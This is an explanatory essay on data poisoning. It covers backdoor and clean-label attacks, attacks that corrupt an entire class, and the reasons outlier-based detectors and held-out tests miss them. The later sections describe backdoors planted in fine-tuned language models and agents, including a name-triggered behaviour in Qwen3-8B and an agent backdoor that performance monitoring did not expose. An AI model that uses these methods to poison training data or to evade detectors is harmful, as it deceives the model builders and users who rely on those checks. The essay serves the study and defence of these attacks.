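# Why outlier detection fails when data poisoning affects a whole class, and what poisoning detectors assume

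## Data poisoning and two ways to count corrupted examples

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes an attacker who controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". Attackers can do this because developers collect examples from anonymous and unverified sources on the web (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*). An outsider can leave corrupted files online for a scraper to collect, or send them straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

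Many poisoning detectors search each class for examples that look unlike the rest. This makes sense only if most of the class is clean, which a low poisoning rate across the whole dataset does not guarantee. An attacker who corrupts one example in a thousand can still corrupt every example in a small class.

### Classifiers and learned representations

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier learns from a training set of labelled inputs. CIFAR-10, the usual dataset for experiments, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes (airplane, bird, frog and so on) of 5,000 each. A class is all the examples with the same label, so a photograph of a dog labelled "frog" belongs to the frog class. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to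 the supplied label, whether or not that label is correct.

A neural network computes its answer in layers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classification layer, which turns those numbers into a label. The list is the input's learned representation. It has 8,192 numbers per image in the small CIFAR-10 network from *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026). Inputs that the network processes similarly tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two lists is a more useful measure of similarity than a comparison of raw pixels. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed that one common kind of poisoning tends to leave a statistical trace in these representations, and many detectors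 look for it there. But the defender often obtains the representation by training on the suspect data, so any corrupted examples have already influenced which inputs get similar representations.

### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to lower the model's overall accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues describe such an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam filled with words from legitimate email, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry point out in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* that anyone who tests the model on clean data held back from training will see the drop in accuracy.

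A targeted attack tries to cause one or a few chosen errors without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Shafahi and colleagues (2018) manipulated an image classifier in this way using altered images of frogs, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. One altered image was enough when the victim adapted an already trained network to a new task, but the attack took about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

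Backdoor attacks are more flexible, because the attacker need not decide in advance which inputs the model should get wrong. The attacker adds a mark, such as a small pattern in one corner, to some training examples that carry a chosen label, and the model learns to link the mark with the label. After training, the attacker can add the same mark, called a trigger, to any input to push the prediction towards that label. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so a test on held-out data reveals little. However, the attacker must be able to alter both the training data and the inputs the model receives after training.

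### Relabelling and clean-label attacks

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg copied photographs of stop signs from a set of US traffic signs and pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy. They labeled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

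This is a relabelling attack, in which the poisoned examples carry a wrong label. Its weakness is that a person can see the error. Turner and colleagues hid 100 relabelled images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 and ranked the whole set using a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 images whose labels the classifier assigned the lowest probability included more than 20 of the poisoned ones, which looked plainly mislabelled.

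A clean-label attack changes the input and leaves the correct label in place. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) gives the example of a bird photograph, still labelled "bird", with a small pattern added. The pattern alone has little effect, because the model can recognise the bird from its shape and colour without it. Even with the pattern on a quarter of a class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted each image slightly before adding the pattern, so that the bird was harder for a model to recognise but a person could still see it. With that change, 75 images were enough to pass 50% success on half the classes.

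The boundary between the two kinds of attack is not always clear. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some published attacks described as clean-label produce images that do not look both natural and correctly labelled to a person.

### Share of the dataset, share of the class

How much of the data has the attacker corrupted? The answer depends on the denominator. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has corrupted. The class contamination share is the share of the examples carrying one label that the attacker has corrupted. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define both formally, under the names "poisoning ratio" and "class poisoning ratio". If all the corrupted examples carry the same label, a simple relation holds:

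class contamination share = poisoning rate ÷ the class's share of the final dataset

A class is usually a small part of a dataset, so the same number of corrupted examples makes up a larger fraction of the class than of the whole dataset.

In a relabelling attack, the attacker moves examples from other classes into a target class. If the target class originally held a fraction q of the dataset and the attacker moves in a further fraction p, the class contamination share is p/(q + p). Tamang uses this formula to explain why the same poisoning rate can have very different effects. Each class in CIFAR-10 holds 10% of the data, so relabelling 10% of the dataset into one class puts 5,000 corrupt images beside 5,000 sound ones, a share of 50%. Tamang ran the same attack at the same rate on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 chest X-rays with two labels. The target class began with 1,214 images and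 the attack added 471, so the share was only 28.0%. The formula also covers an attacker who adds new examples from outside, provided that p and q are fractions of the same total.

Inserting examples this way never makes a class 100% corrupt, because the clean examples remain. To make a class 90% corrupt, the attacker must insert nine times as many examples as it originally held, and to make it 99% corrupt, 99 times as many. Relabelling has a lower limit, because the attacker can only use examples already in the dataset. If an attacker relabelled every image in the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 as the target class, 90% of the dataset would be corrupt, and 10% of the target class would still be clean.

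If an attacker alters existing examples instead, the class does not grow. Its share of the data stays at q, so corrupting a fraction p of the dataset gives a contamination share of p/q, which reaches 100% when p equals q. Turner and colleagues tested clean-label attacks at 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 images of a single CIFAR-10 class. The last figure is the entire class, or 10% of the dataset. A poisoning rate of 10% therefore leaves half of the target class uncorrupted in a relabelling attack but none of it in a whole-class attack, which alters every training example of a class.

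The numbers become more lopsided with more classes. CIFAR-100 divides its images equally among 100 classes, and the common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size.

| Dataset | Class contamination share after relabelling 1% of the dataset into one class | The same after relabelling 10% | Poisoning rate when the attacker alters one whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 50% | 10% |
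| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 90.9% | 1% |
| ImageNet | about 91% | about 99% | about 0.1% |

Insertion produces a wholly corrupt class only when the class had no sound examples to begin with, so that q is zero. This can happen in practice. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) note in *Narcissus* that builders of face-recognition datasets often pool photographs from many users. In such a dataset each person is a class, so a user who supplies all the photographs of their own face controls that whole class while affecting almost none of the remaining data.

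### What counts as a small attack

Researchers tend to judge the size of an attack by the poisoning rate. Cinà and colleagues, in their survey, class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poisoning, which would include corrupting an entire CIFAR-10 class, since each class is 10% of the training set. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work usually uses rates of 5% or lower, on the reasoning that an outsider can reach only a little of the data and must avoid alerting the model's builder. That reasoning sensibly limits how much data the attacker can corrupt, but not how much of the corruption falls in one class. In any dataset with 20 or more equally sized classes, an attacker who can corrupt 5% of the data can alter every example of one class, even though only a small share of the whole dataset is corrupt.

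Unequal classes widen the gap. *RPP* (2026) reports that in extremely imbalanced datasets a poisoning rate of 0.3% can give an attack more than 95% success. Corrupt examples at that rate would make up half of a class that had held 0.3% of the data, but a negligible part of a large class. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the percentage poisoned is fixed, and they conclude that the percentage is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

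The term "poisoning rate" is also ambiguous, because some papers use it for the corrupted share of a class rather than of the whole dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) does this for clean-label attacks only, so a rate of 0.5 there means half of the target class, which would be 5% of a dataset with ten equal classes. Turner and colleagues report 75 images as 1.5% of the class for a clean-label attack and, in the same paper, as 0.15% of the dataset for a relabelling attack. Zeng and colleagues give both figures for their own attack, 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. A reader who compares percentages across papers without checking the denominator can be wrong by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10, and by more where each class is a smaller share of the dataset.

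### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the attacker's label. It is rarely zero even without an attack, because models make ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, Tamang measured 3.9% with no poisoning and 91.7% after relabelling 1% of the dataset.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Poisoned examples are usually scarce, so even with a low false positive rate, most of the flagged examples can be clean. If 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, a detector that caught all 100 at a false positive rate of 3% would also flag about 1,500 clean images, which would make up about 94% of the images it flagged.

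Both rates depend on the defender's alarm threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which requires no threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned example above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC requires both clean and poisoned examples. Tamang notes that it is undefined on a dataset without poisoned examples, since there is nothing to rank above the clean ones. A wholly corrupt class has no clean examples, so neither the false positive rate nor AUROC is defined within it. Anyone who reports an AUROC for a whole-class attack must have taken the clean examples from somewhere else.

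## Attacks that alter every example of a class

After a whole-class attack, every example with a particular label in the final training set is corrupted, whether the attacker altered, relabelled or inserted it. The corrupted examples need not have anything else in common, although in most published attacks they share a mark.

The definition depends on how much of a class the attacker corrupts, not on the attacker's goal for that class. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) presents an attack that makes a model fail on one "victim" class while it stays accurate on the others. The attacker mixes a limited number of crafted images into clean training data, so this is not a whole-class attack. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) tests defences against clean-label attacks that come closer, marking 80% of the target class and leaving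 1,000 clean images in CIFAR-10. Experiments with invisible noise have shown that a clean remainder like this matters a great deal.

### One pixel in every image

In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) carried out an early whole-class attack with a very small mark. They picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every training image of one class, which changed about 0.03% of the values in each image. They left the labels alone and trained networks on the altered dataset as usual. Then they changed the same pixel in test images of a second class and counted how many the networks misclassified.

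They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View, and six networks of different designs and sizes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, errors after clean training | CIFAR-10, errors after the attack | SVHN, errors after clean training | SVHN, errors after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97% |
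| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18 adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

The standard ResNet-18 was the most resistant, probably because it was designed for much larger images than these datasets contain. The version adapted to small images was far more vulnerable. The percentages include every error on the second class, whether or not the network predicted the attacker's class, so they are upper limits on the attack success rate. The CIFAR-10 results also come from a single pair of classes.

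Alberti and colleagues note that median filtering, JPEG compression or random changes to the images during training could remove the single altered pixel or weaken its effect, and their preliminary tests suggest that larger images need more altered pixels. Still, their one-pixel attack worked, while the plain corner pattern of Turner and colleagues, which covered nine pixels, mostly failed when a quarter of the class carried it. The two experiments used different networks and training procedures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a much weaker mark is enough if every image in the class has it.

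### Noise that makes a class unlearnable

Some people who alter a whole class of training data see themselves as defenders, though to whoever trains the model the result is data poisoning. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a method meant to let people publish photographs that nobody could use to train a model. It adds noise too faint for a person to notice, chosen to push the training loss on each image close to zero. Training corrects a model only where the loss is high, so the model learns little about what the photograph shows. The noise can differ from image to image, or it can be class-wise, with the same pattern added to every image of a class.

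Huang and colleagues first added class-wise noise, a single pattern shared by every image in a class, to all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images fell from 94.95% to 16.42%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They then altered only the bird class. The network misclassified almost all clean test images of birds, but the other nine classes were hardly affected. Giving each bird image its own noise pattern also worked, though less completely, so a whole-class attack can succeed without a shared pattern.

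The effect depends on altering every training image. A network trained with class-wise noise on a random 80% of its images still reached 87.23% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone. The noisy images contributed very little, but the clean ones were enough to learn from. Accuracy fell by about eight points as the altered share rose from zero to 80%, and by about 71 points as it rose from 80% to 100%. Experiments that alter only 80% of a class are therefore a poor guide to what happens when no clean examples remain.

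The researchers also tried the method on face recognition, where each person is a class. They added noise to all the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575, less than 0.5% of the classes. The trained network identified those 50 people in clean photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The noise had stopped the network from connecting their faces with their labels, but it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs from this group showed the same person, because it had learned the general features of faces from the other 10,525 people.

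Noise that makes images so easy to fit may also give it away to detectors that track how fast a model learns each example.

### Relabelling a whole class

Relabelling can also corrupt every example of a class, but only if the attacker moves the genuine examples out of that class. If an attacker relabels every bird in CIFAR-10 as a frog, only half of the frog class is corrupt, because the genuine frogs are still in it. The attacker can move them out by swapping the two labels, which makes both classes entirely corrupt at a poisoning rate of 20%.

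After a swap, no example stands out from the rest of its class. The examples labelled "frog" are all ordinary photographs of birds, and they resemble one another as much as they did before. A person who looked at a few would notice the wrong labels at once, but could miss a one-pixel mark or faint noise. Partial relabelling is also much weaker. Zhao and Lao found that injecting images with the attacker's chosen label into the training data neither lowered overall accuracy much nor led the model to assign that label to images from other classes.

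### Sufficient marks and necessary marks

The one-pixel attack made networks misclassify marked images, but it also made them fail on unmarked images of the altered class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, explained how an attacker could get the first effect without the second. To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker needs a mark that is sufficient but not necessary for a label. Adding the mark to an input is enough to make the model give that label, but the model still recognises ordinary images of the class without it.

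Barni and colleagues therefore marked only part of the class. They added a faint brightness gradient to between 20% and 40% of the training images of one digit in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At 40%, the networks assigned 69% to 91% of marked test images from other classes to the target digit, depending on the digit. A stronger gradient at test time raised this to between 90% and 99%. Accuracy on unmarked digits stayed above 97%. At 20%, success with the weaker gradient ranged from 23% to 77%, and it dropped quickly with fewer marked images.

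Results on German traffic signs varied more. With 20% of the target class marked, success ranged from 26% to 93% depending on the sign and the strength of the mark. Those averages cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so they overstate how well the method works across all classes.

Barni and colleagues warn against marking too large a share of the class, because the network would then rely on the mark and fail to learn the class's real features. Suppose a class has 5,000 bird photographs and the network learns the rule "answer bird exactly when the mark is present". If 40% of the birds are marked, the rule gets the other 3,000 wrong, and training pushes the network away from it. If 99% are marked, the rule fails on only 50 images. If all are marked, the rule makes no errors on the training data, so training does not correct it.

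But a rule based on beaks and feathers would also fit the data perfectly. The network adopts whichever rule is easier to learn. Turner and colleagues distorted their images to make the real content harder to use. When they altered an entire class this way, the model misclassified all the clean test images of that class. They concluded that it was relying entirely on the mark.

The researchers also examined a partial attack on 300 of the 5,000 images in the automobile class. The loss on these images was low throughout training when the mark was present and stayed high when they removed it. So even in a partial attack, the model relied on the mark for these images. Unlike in an attack on the whole class, it still learned what an automobile looks like from the other 4,700 images.

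A mark on every corrupted example is not always enough either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a network that could already classify all ten MNIST digits and trained it further on a new set. Every example labelled "7" in this set was a digit from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, and the set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When they then added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% as 7s. It could fit the false labels using the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, so it had little need of the patch.

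When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Every example labelled "7" was corrupt in both cases, but with the added digits, the shapes no longer predicted the false label, so the network had to use the patch. In the one-pixel attack, the mark predicted the label from the start because it appeared on every image of one class and on no others.

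### What the attacker gains and pays

An attacker who corrupts a whole class leaves a detector no clean examples of that class to compare against. The attacker can also use a weaker mark, because the model may learn to treat the mark as necessary as well as sufficient for assigning an example to the class, which Barni and colleagues say makes the attack easier.

An attacker can now create a working backdoor by altering a small fraction of a class. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label attack that marks 20 images, or 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over all ten target classes, the attack had a 93.04% success rate, and the models kept 94.43% accuracy. Poisoning a large share of a class doesn't guarantee success either. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) adapted two existing attacks to clean labels and poisoned 80% of a class with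 each, but neither created a backdoor. The main reason to alter every example is therefore to leave a detector no clean examples in the class for comparison, or to make the class unrecognisable.

This attack requires access to every example in the class, which Guo and colleagues consider unrealistic for someone who controls only part of the data collection. Their objection is strong when a class comes from thousands of unrelated websites. It is weaker in face recognition, where one person may supply all the photographs in a class, and it does not apply when one party prepares the entire dataset. Alberti and colleagues considered this last case, in which an attacker publishes a large, useful and slightly altered dataset and waits for others to download it.

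Altering every example of a class also makes the model less accurate on unmarked examples of that class. This is the aim for someone who wants to make photographs unlearnable, but it is a risk for someone planting a backdoor, because users may notice that the model fails on one kind of input. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would not want this effect and suggest altering only half of the class as one way to develop the attack.

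The source of the test data affects whether a model's builder notices the attack before release. Builders often shuffle a dataset and hold part of it back for testing. If the attacker altered the class before the split, the held-back examples carry the mark too, and a model that relies on the mark classifies them correctly. Alberti and colleagues reproduced this by altering the validation images, used to check accuracy during training, in the same way as the training images. The accuracy curves for the altered and unaltered datasets showed no significant difference. Such a test would also miss a swap of two labels, because the held-back labels would be swapped too.

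An independently collected test set reveals the damage, but the overall accuracy may hide it. If a model with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fails completely on one class, it loses about nine points, which is easy to notice. With 100 equal classes the loss is less than one point, and with 1,000 it is less than a tenth of a point, small enough to pass for ordinary variation between training runs. The builder therefore has to check the accuracy of each class separately. Even then, a failing class doesn't prove poisoning, since an innocent difference between the training and test photographs could have the same effect.

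### One camera, a copyright stamp and a single supplier

Suppose a photographer took every picture of one class with the same camera, and the camera left a faint pattern on all of them. This is not a whole-class attack, because no attacker corrupted the data. But an attacker who added the pattern deliberately could produce an identical training set, and the trained model would then be identical too. The model might fail on pictures of that class from other cameras, and it might assign the class to any image with the pattern. Whether a training set counts as attacked therefore depends on how it was produced. Whether a detector could determine that from the images alone is a separate question.

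A copyright stamp on most images of a class also fails the definition because some images lack it. If 4,500 of 5,000 images carry the stamp, a model that treated it as necessary for the label would misclassify the other 500 in training. Even if an attacker had added the stamps, the class contamination share would be 90%, which makes this a heavy partial attack. The stamp could still become sufficient for the model to assign the label.

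A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so it has no classes in the strict sense. The nearest equivalent to a class is the data from one source. Developers often fine-tune language models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that these examples often come from external contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate.

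Studies differ on how much of the data such an attacker controls. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), an outside provider contributes only a small fraction of the fine-tuning data. *P2P* (2025) considers a developer who has no data for the task and may hand the entire annotation job to the attacker. If the task is classification, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, that attacker can alter every example of a class. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) includes an attacker who corrupts the environment in which a developer records an AI agent's actions for later training, without ever touching the dataset. When the attacker poisoned the training data directly, the backdoored agents completed their normal tasks as well as clean ones, so monitoring performance did not expose the attack.

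Clarke and colleagues found cases where a fine-tuning set made up entirely of corrupt examples was harmless until someone added clean data. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and asked ordinary questions. The copies never answered in German, whether or not the question mentioned Michael. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

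With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero when all or none of the examples were corrupt, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were corrupt. Extra training on the corrupt lists alone did not produce the effect.

The proposed explanation resembles the one for the MNIST digits. In the corrupt lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the hidden tendency to either. The task is the more prominent of the two, and training attributes the tendency to it. Ordinary questions do not involve number lists, so nothing shows. Clean lists rule out the task as the explanation and leave the name. The researchers express this in a simple regression model:

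L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + sN))

L is the fraction of the tendency that appears when a question contains the name, P is the number of corrupt examples, N is the number of clean ones, and s measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the corrupt ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to tie the tendency to the task and to the name, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. If we use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values, then 5,000 corrupt examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, s is zero and adding them does not change L.

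The pattern has exceptions, which the formula does not explain. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more corrupt examples alone. Qwen3-8B also learned it without clean data when the researchers added the name only after the German-speaking model had written the lists. In another experiment, fine-tuning on risky financial advice made a model behave badly on every prompt. A wholly corrupt source can therefore have no visible effect, plant a backdoor or change the model's behaviour generally. The language-model experiments used only two small models and data the researchers constructed themselves.

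The mixture of 5,000 corrupt lists and 100,000 clean ones is the closest counterpart to a whole-class attack, because every example that mentions Michael is corrupt, even though less than 5% of the dataset is. A developer who tested the corrupt supplier's data by fine-tuning a model on it alone would have found no German answers and might have approved the data for the mixture.

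## What an outlier detector treats as normal

An outlier score says how far an example lies from a baseline, the set of examples that a detector takes as normal. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, describe the usual method as fitting the majority of the data first and then flagging the points that deviate from the fit. The claim that a whole-class attack defeats this method rests on four premises:

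1. An outlier score measures distance from a baseline.
2. A defender without a trusted set (examples known from outside the dataset to be sound) has to estimate the baseline from the suspect class itself.
3. The estimate describes the sound examples only if they dominate the class.
4. After a whole-class attack, the class contains no sound examples.

If all four conditions hold, the baseline matches the poisoned examples, so they lie as close to it as clean examples would to a clean baseline. The scores then can't show which examples are poisoned, or even that the class is poisoned.

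The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* fits this description closely. For each class, the defender computes the mean m of the learned representations and the direction v along which they vary most. An example with representation z then gets the score

score = ((z − m) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Both m and v come from the suspect class. The method's guarantee assumes that the class consists of a large clean group and a small corrupted one, with the corrupted share below one half.

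### How much corruption an estimate can take

Rousseeuw and Hubert take five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. If someone misplaces the decimal point in the fourth and writes 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is still 6.28.

A common rule for finding outliers subtracts the mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) and flags any score above 2.5 or below −2.5. Here the wrong value scores only 1.79 because it shifts the mean towards itself and raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, an effect statisticians call masking. No error in a list of five numbers can score above 1.79 under this rule, however large it is. If the rule instead uses the median and a measure of spread based on distances from the median, the wrong value scores 1,277.5.

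But the median also fails when most of the measurements are wrong. Suppose the decimal point slips in three of the five, giving 6.27, 6.34, 62.5, 63.1 and 62.8. The median is now 62.5. The three wrong values score between 0 and 0.7, the two correct ones score about −63, and the rule flags the correct ones. If the decimal point slips in all five, the scores are −0.22, 1.35, −0.67, 0.67 and 0, the same as for the five correct measurements, so it is impossible to tell from the list alone that every number is ten times too large.

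The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing a single value can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the dataset grows. The median has a breakdown point of about 50%, which Rousseeuw and Hubert call the best possible value, "since the clean data need to be in the majority".

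*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves this limit for every estimator that moves with the data, so that adding any amount to every number changes the estimate by the same amount. To see why, suppose three of six sound measurements are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and an attacker can replace the other three. The attacker could replace them with 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8, or with −98.7, −98.5 and −98.2. The first corrupted list is the second with 100 added to every number, so the two estimates differ by exactly 100. At least one of them must therefore be 50 or more away from the estimate for the sound data. The attacker can make the shift as large as they like, so replacing half of the data is enough to break any estimator of this kind.

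The collapse can be sudden. In their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"* (2005), Davies and Gather start with 20 numbers scattered around zero and move them about 200 units to the right, one at a time. The median is still about zero after nine moves, then jumps to about 100 on the tenth.

However, the proof depends on the two halves of the list being exact copies, apart from the shift. Davies and Gather point out that if one number changes slightly, say from 101.5 to 101.51, it is easy to define an estimator that does not break down on that list. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, replies that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one bad list is enough. That reply is convincing for data poisoning, because the attacker chooses the list.

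A more serious objection to the third premise is that sound examples can sometimes be found even when they are a minority, if they have a recognisable form that the corrupted ones lack. Davies and Gather describe data in which 99% of the points are noise and the remaining 1% lie very close to a straight line. A method that looks for lines may well find that 1%. This helps against a careless attacker who corrupts most of a class, but a whole-class attack leaves no sound examples to find.

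### Swapping the names "clean" and "poisoned"

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses symmetry to explain why the poisoned share of a dataset must stay below one half. Suppose half of a dataset is real and the other half is fake, with the same distribution except for a large shift. The dataset would be identical if the real half were fake and the fake half were real. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

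Real groups rarely have exactly the same shape. If an attacker relabels every bird as a frog, the birds and the genuine frogs probably differ in spread as well as position. But a detector can use that difference only if it already has information about which spread belongs to frogs.

When less than half of the data is sound, the data may contain several groups of similar size. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) notes that the mean of each group is then an equally valid answer, so there is no single correct one. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study datasets in which each example has its own known probability of being corrupt. They state that estimation is impossible in general if all these probabilities are at least one half.

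A weaker version of the symmetry argument applies even when most of the data is sound. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) considers two bell-shaped distributions with slightly different centres. An attacker who controls a small share of the data can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. Even with unlimited data, no one can then tell which centre is the true one. The gap that an attacker can hide this way is proportional to the share they control, so a small share leaves little uncertainty about the centre.

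Having mostly sound data is also not enough without some assumption about what sound data looks like. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution in which only one value repeats, and that value is the mean. Without corruption, we can find the mean by drawing samples until a number appears twice. An attacker can remove all the information about the mean by replacing only the repeated values.

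### Shifting a whole class

The decimal-point example suggests a more general result. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the representations of the n examples in a class, and let m be their mean. Suppose a whole-class attack adds the same vector a to every one of them. The mean then becomes m + a, and the deviation of each example from the mean is

(zᵢ + a) − (m + a) = zᵢ − m

which is what it was before the attack. The distances to the mean are therefore unchanged. So is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, because it depends only on these deviations. The direction of greatest variation comes from the covariance matrix, so the spectral-signature scores are the same too. The vector a also cancels in the distance between any two examples, so a method that groups nearby examples finds the same clusters.

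A detector that uses only these quantities gives the same output for the poisoned class as for the clean one. If it would have flagged 50 odd-looking birds in the clean class, it flags the same 50 after the attack. More data doesn't help, because the two outputs are exactly equal for every example.

The class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues is a shift of this kind in pixel space, except where it would push a pixel past its darkest or brightest possible value. But many detectors work on learned representations, and a neural network does not generally turn a constant change in the pixels into a constant change in the representation. A common type of unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. Suppose two images give such a unit inputs of −3 and 1, so it outputs 0 and 1. If the noise adds 2 to both inputs, they become −1 and 3, and the unit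 outputs 0 and 3, so the gap between its outputs for the two images grows from 1 to 3.

A mark could also reduce the spread. If the network relies on the mark instead of the birds, it may give all the bird images similar representations. The network also changes because the defender trains it on the poisoned data. The proof therefore describes an ideal case, and a real whole-class attack may alter the covariance, the clusters and the scores.

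Such changes are evidence of poisoning only if the defender knows what the class should have looked like. Suppose the poisoned birds vary half as much as clean birds would have. A detector given only the poisoned birds can measure their spread but has nothing to compare it with. General knowledge can sometimes provide a comparison. After the one-pixel attack, for example, all 5,000 images of the class have exactly the same blue value at one position. Anyone who knows that pixel values normally vary between photographs would find this suspicious without seeing any clean birds. They would learn that something is wrong with the class, but every image in it would look equally suspicious.

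If an attacker swaps all the "bird" and "frog" labels, the network still trains on the same images in the same groups, and only the names of two outputs change. Unless the training procedure treats some labels differently from others, any network will learn exactly the same representations with the two names exchanged. No score calculated from these representations can reveal the swap, whether it uses one class or all ten. The defender needs some knowledge of what the word "bird" refers to, which could come from a person, a trusted dataset or another model.

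### Returning several answers instead of one

The symmetry argument shows that a detector can't always pick the right group when sound examples are not a majority, but it doesn't rule out naming a few groups, one of which is right. Charikar and colleagues study this idea as list-decodable learning, which Balcan and others introduced in 2008. An unknown share α of the data is sound, the rest can be anything, and the algorithm must return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) explains that when less than half the data is sound, a single accurate answer is impossible, but it may still be possible to produce a short list that contains one.

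The list can be short because each candidate needs its own supporting data. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for sound data that follows a bell-shaped distribution around an unknown mean. If α is the share of the data that is sound, a candidate mean is consistent when the density of the observed data is everywhere at least α times the density of a bell curve centred on that candidate. Otherwise the data could not contain a sound share of that size around the candidate.

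If several consistent candidates lie far apart and each point in space is assigned to the nearest one, at least half of each candidate's bell curve falls in its own region. Each region must therefore hold at least α/2 of the data. The regions don't overlap, so there can be at most 2/α candidates. If 10% of the data is sound, the limit is 20.

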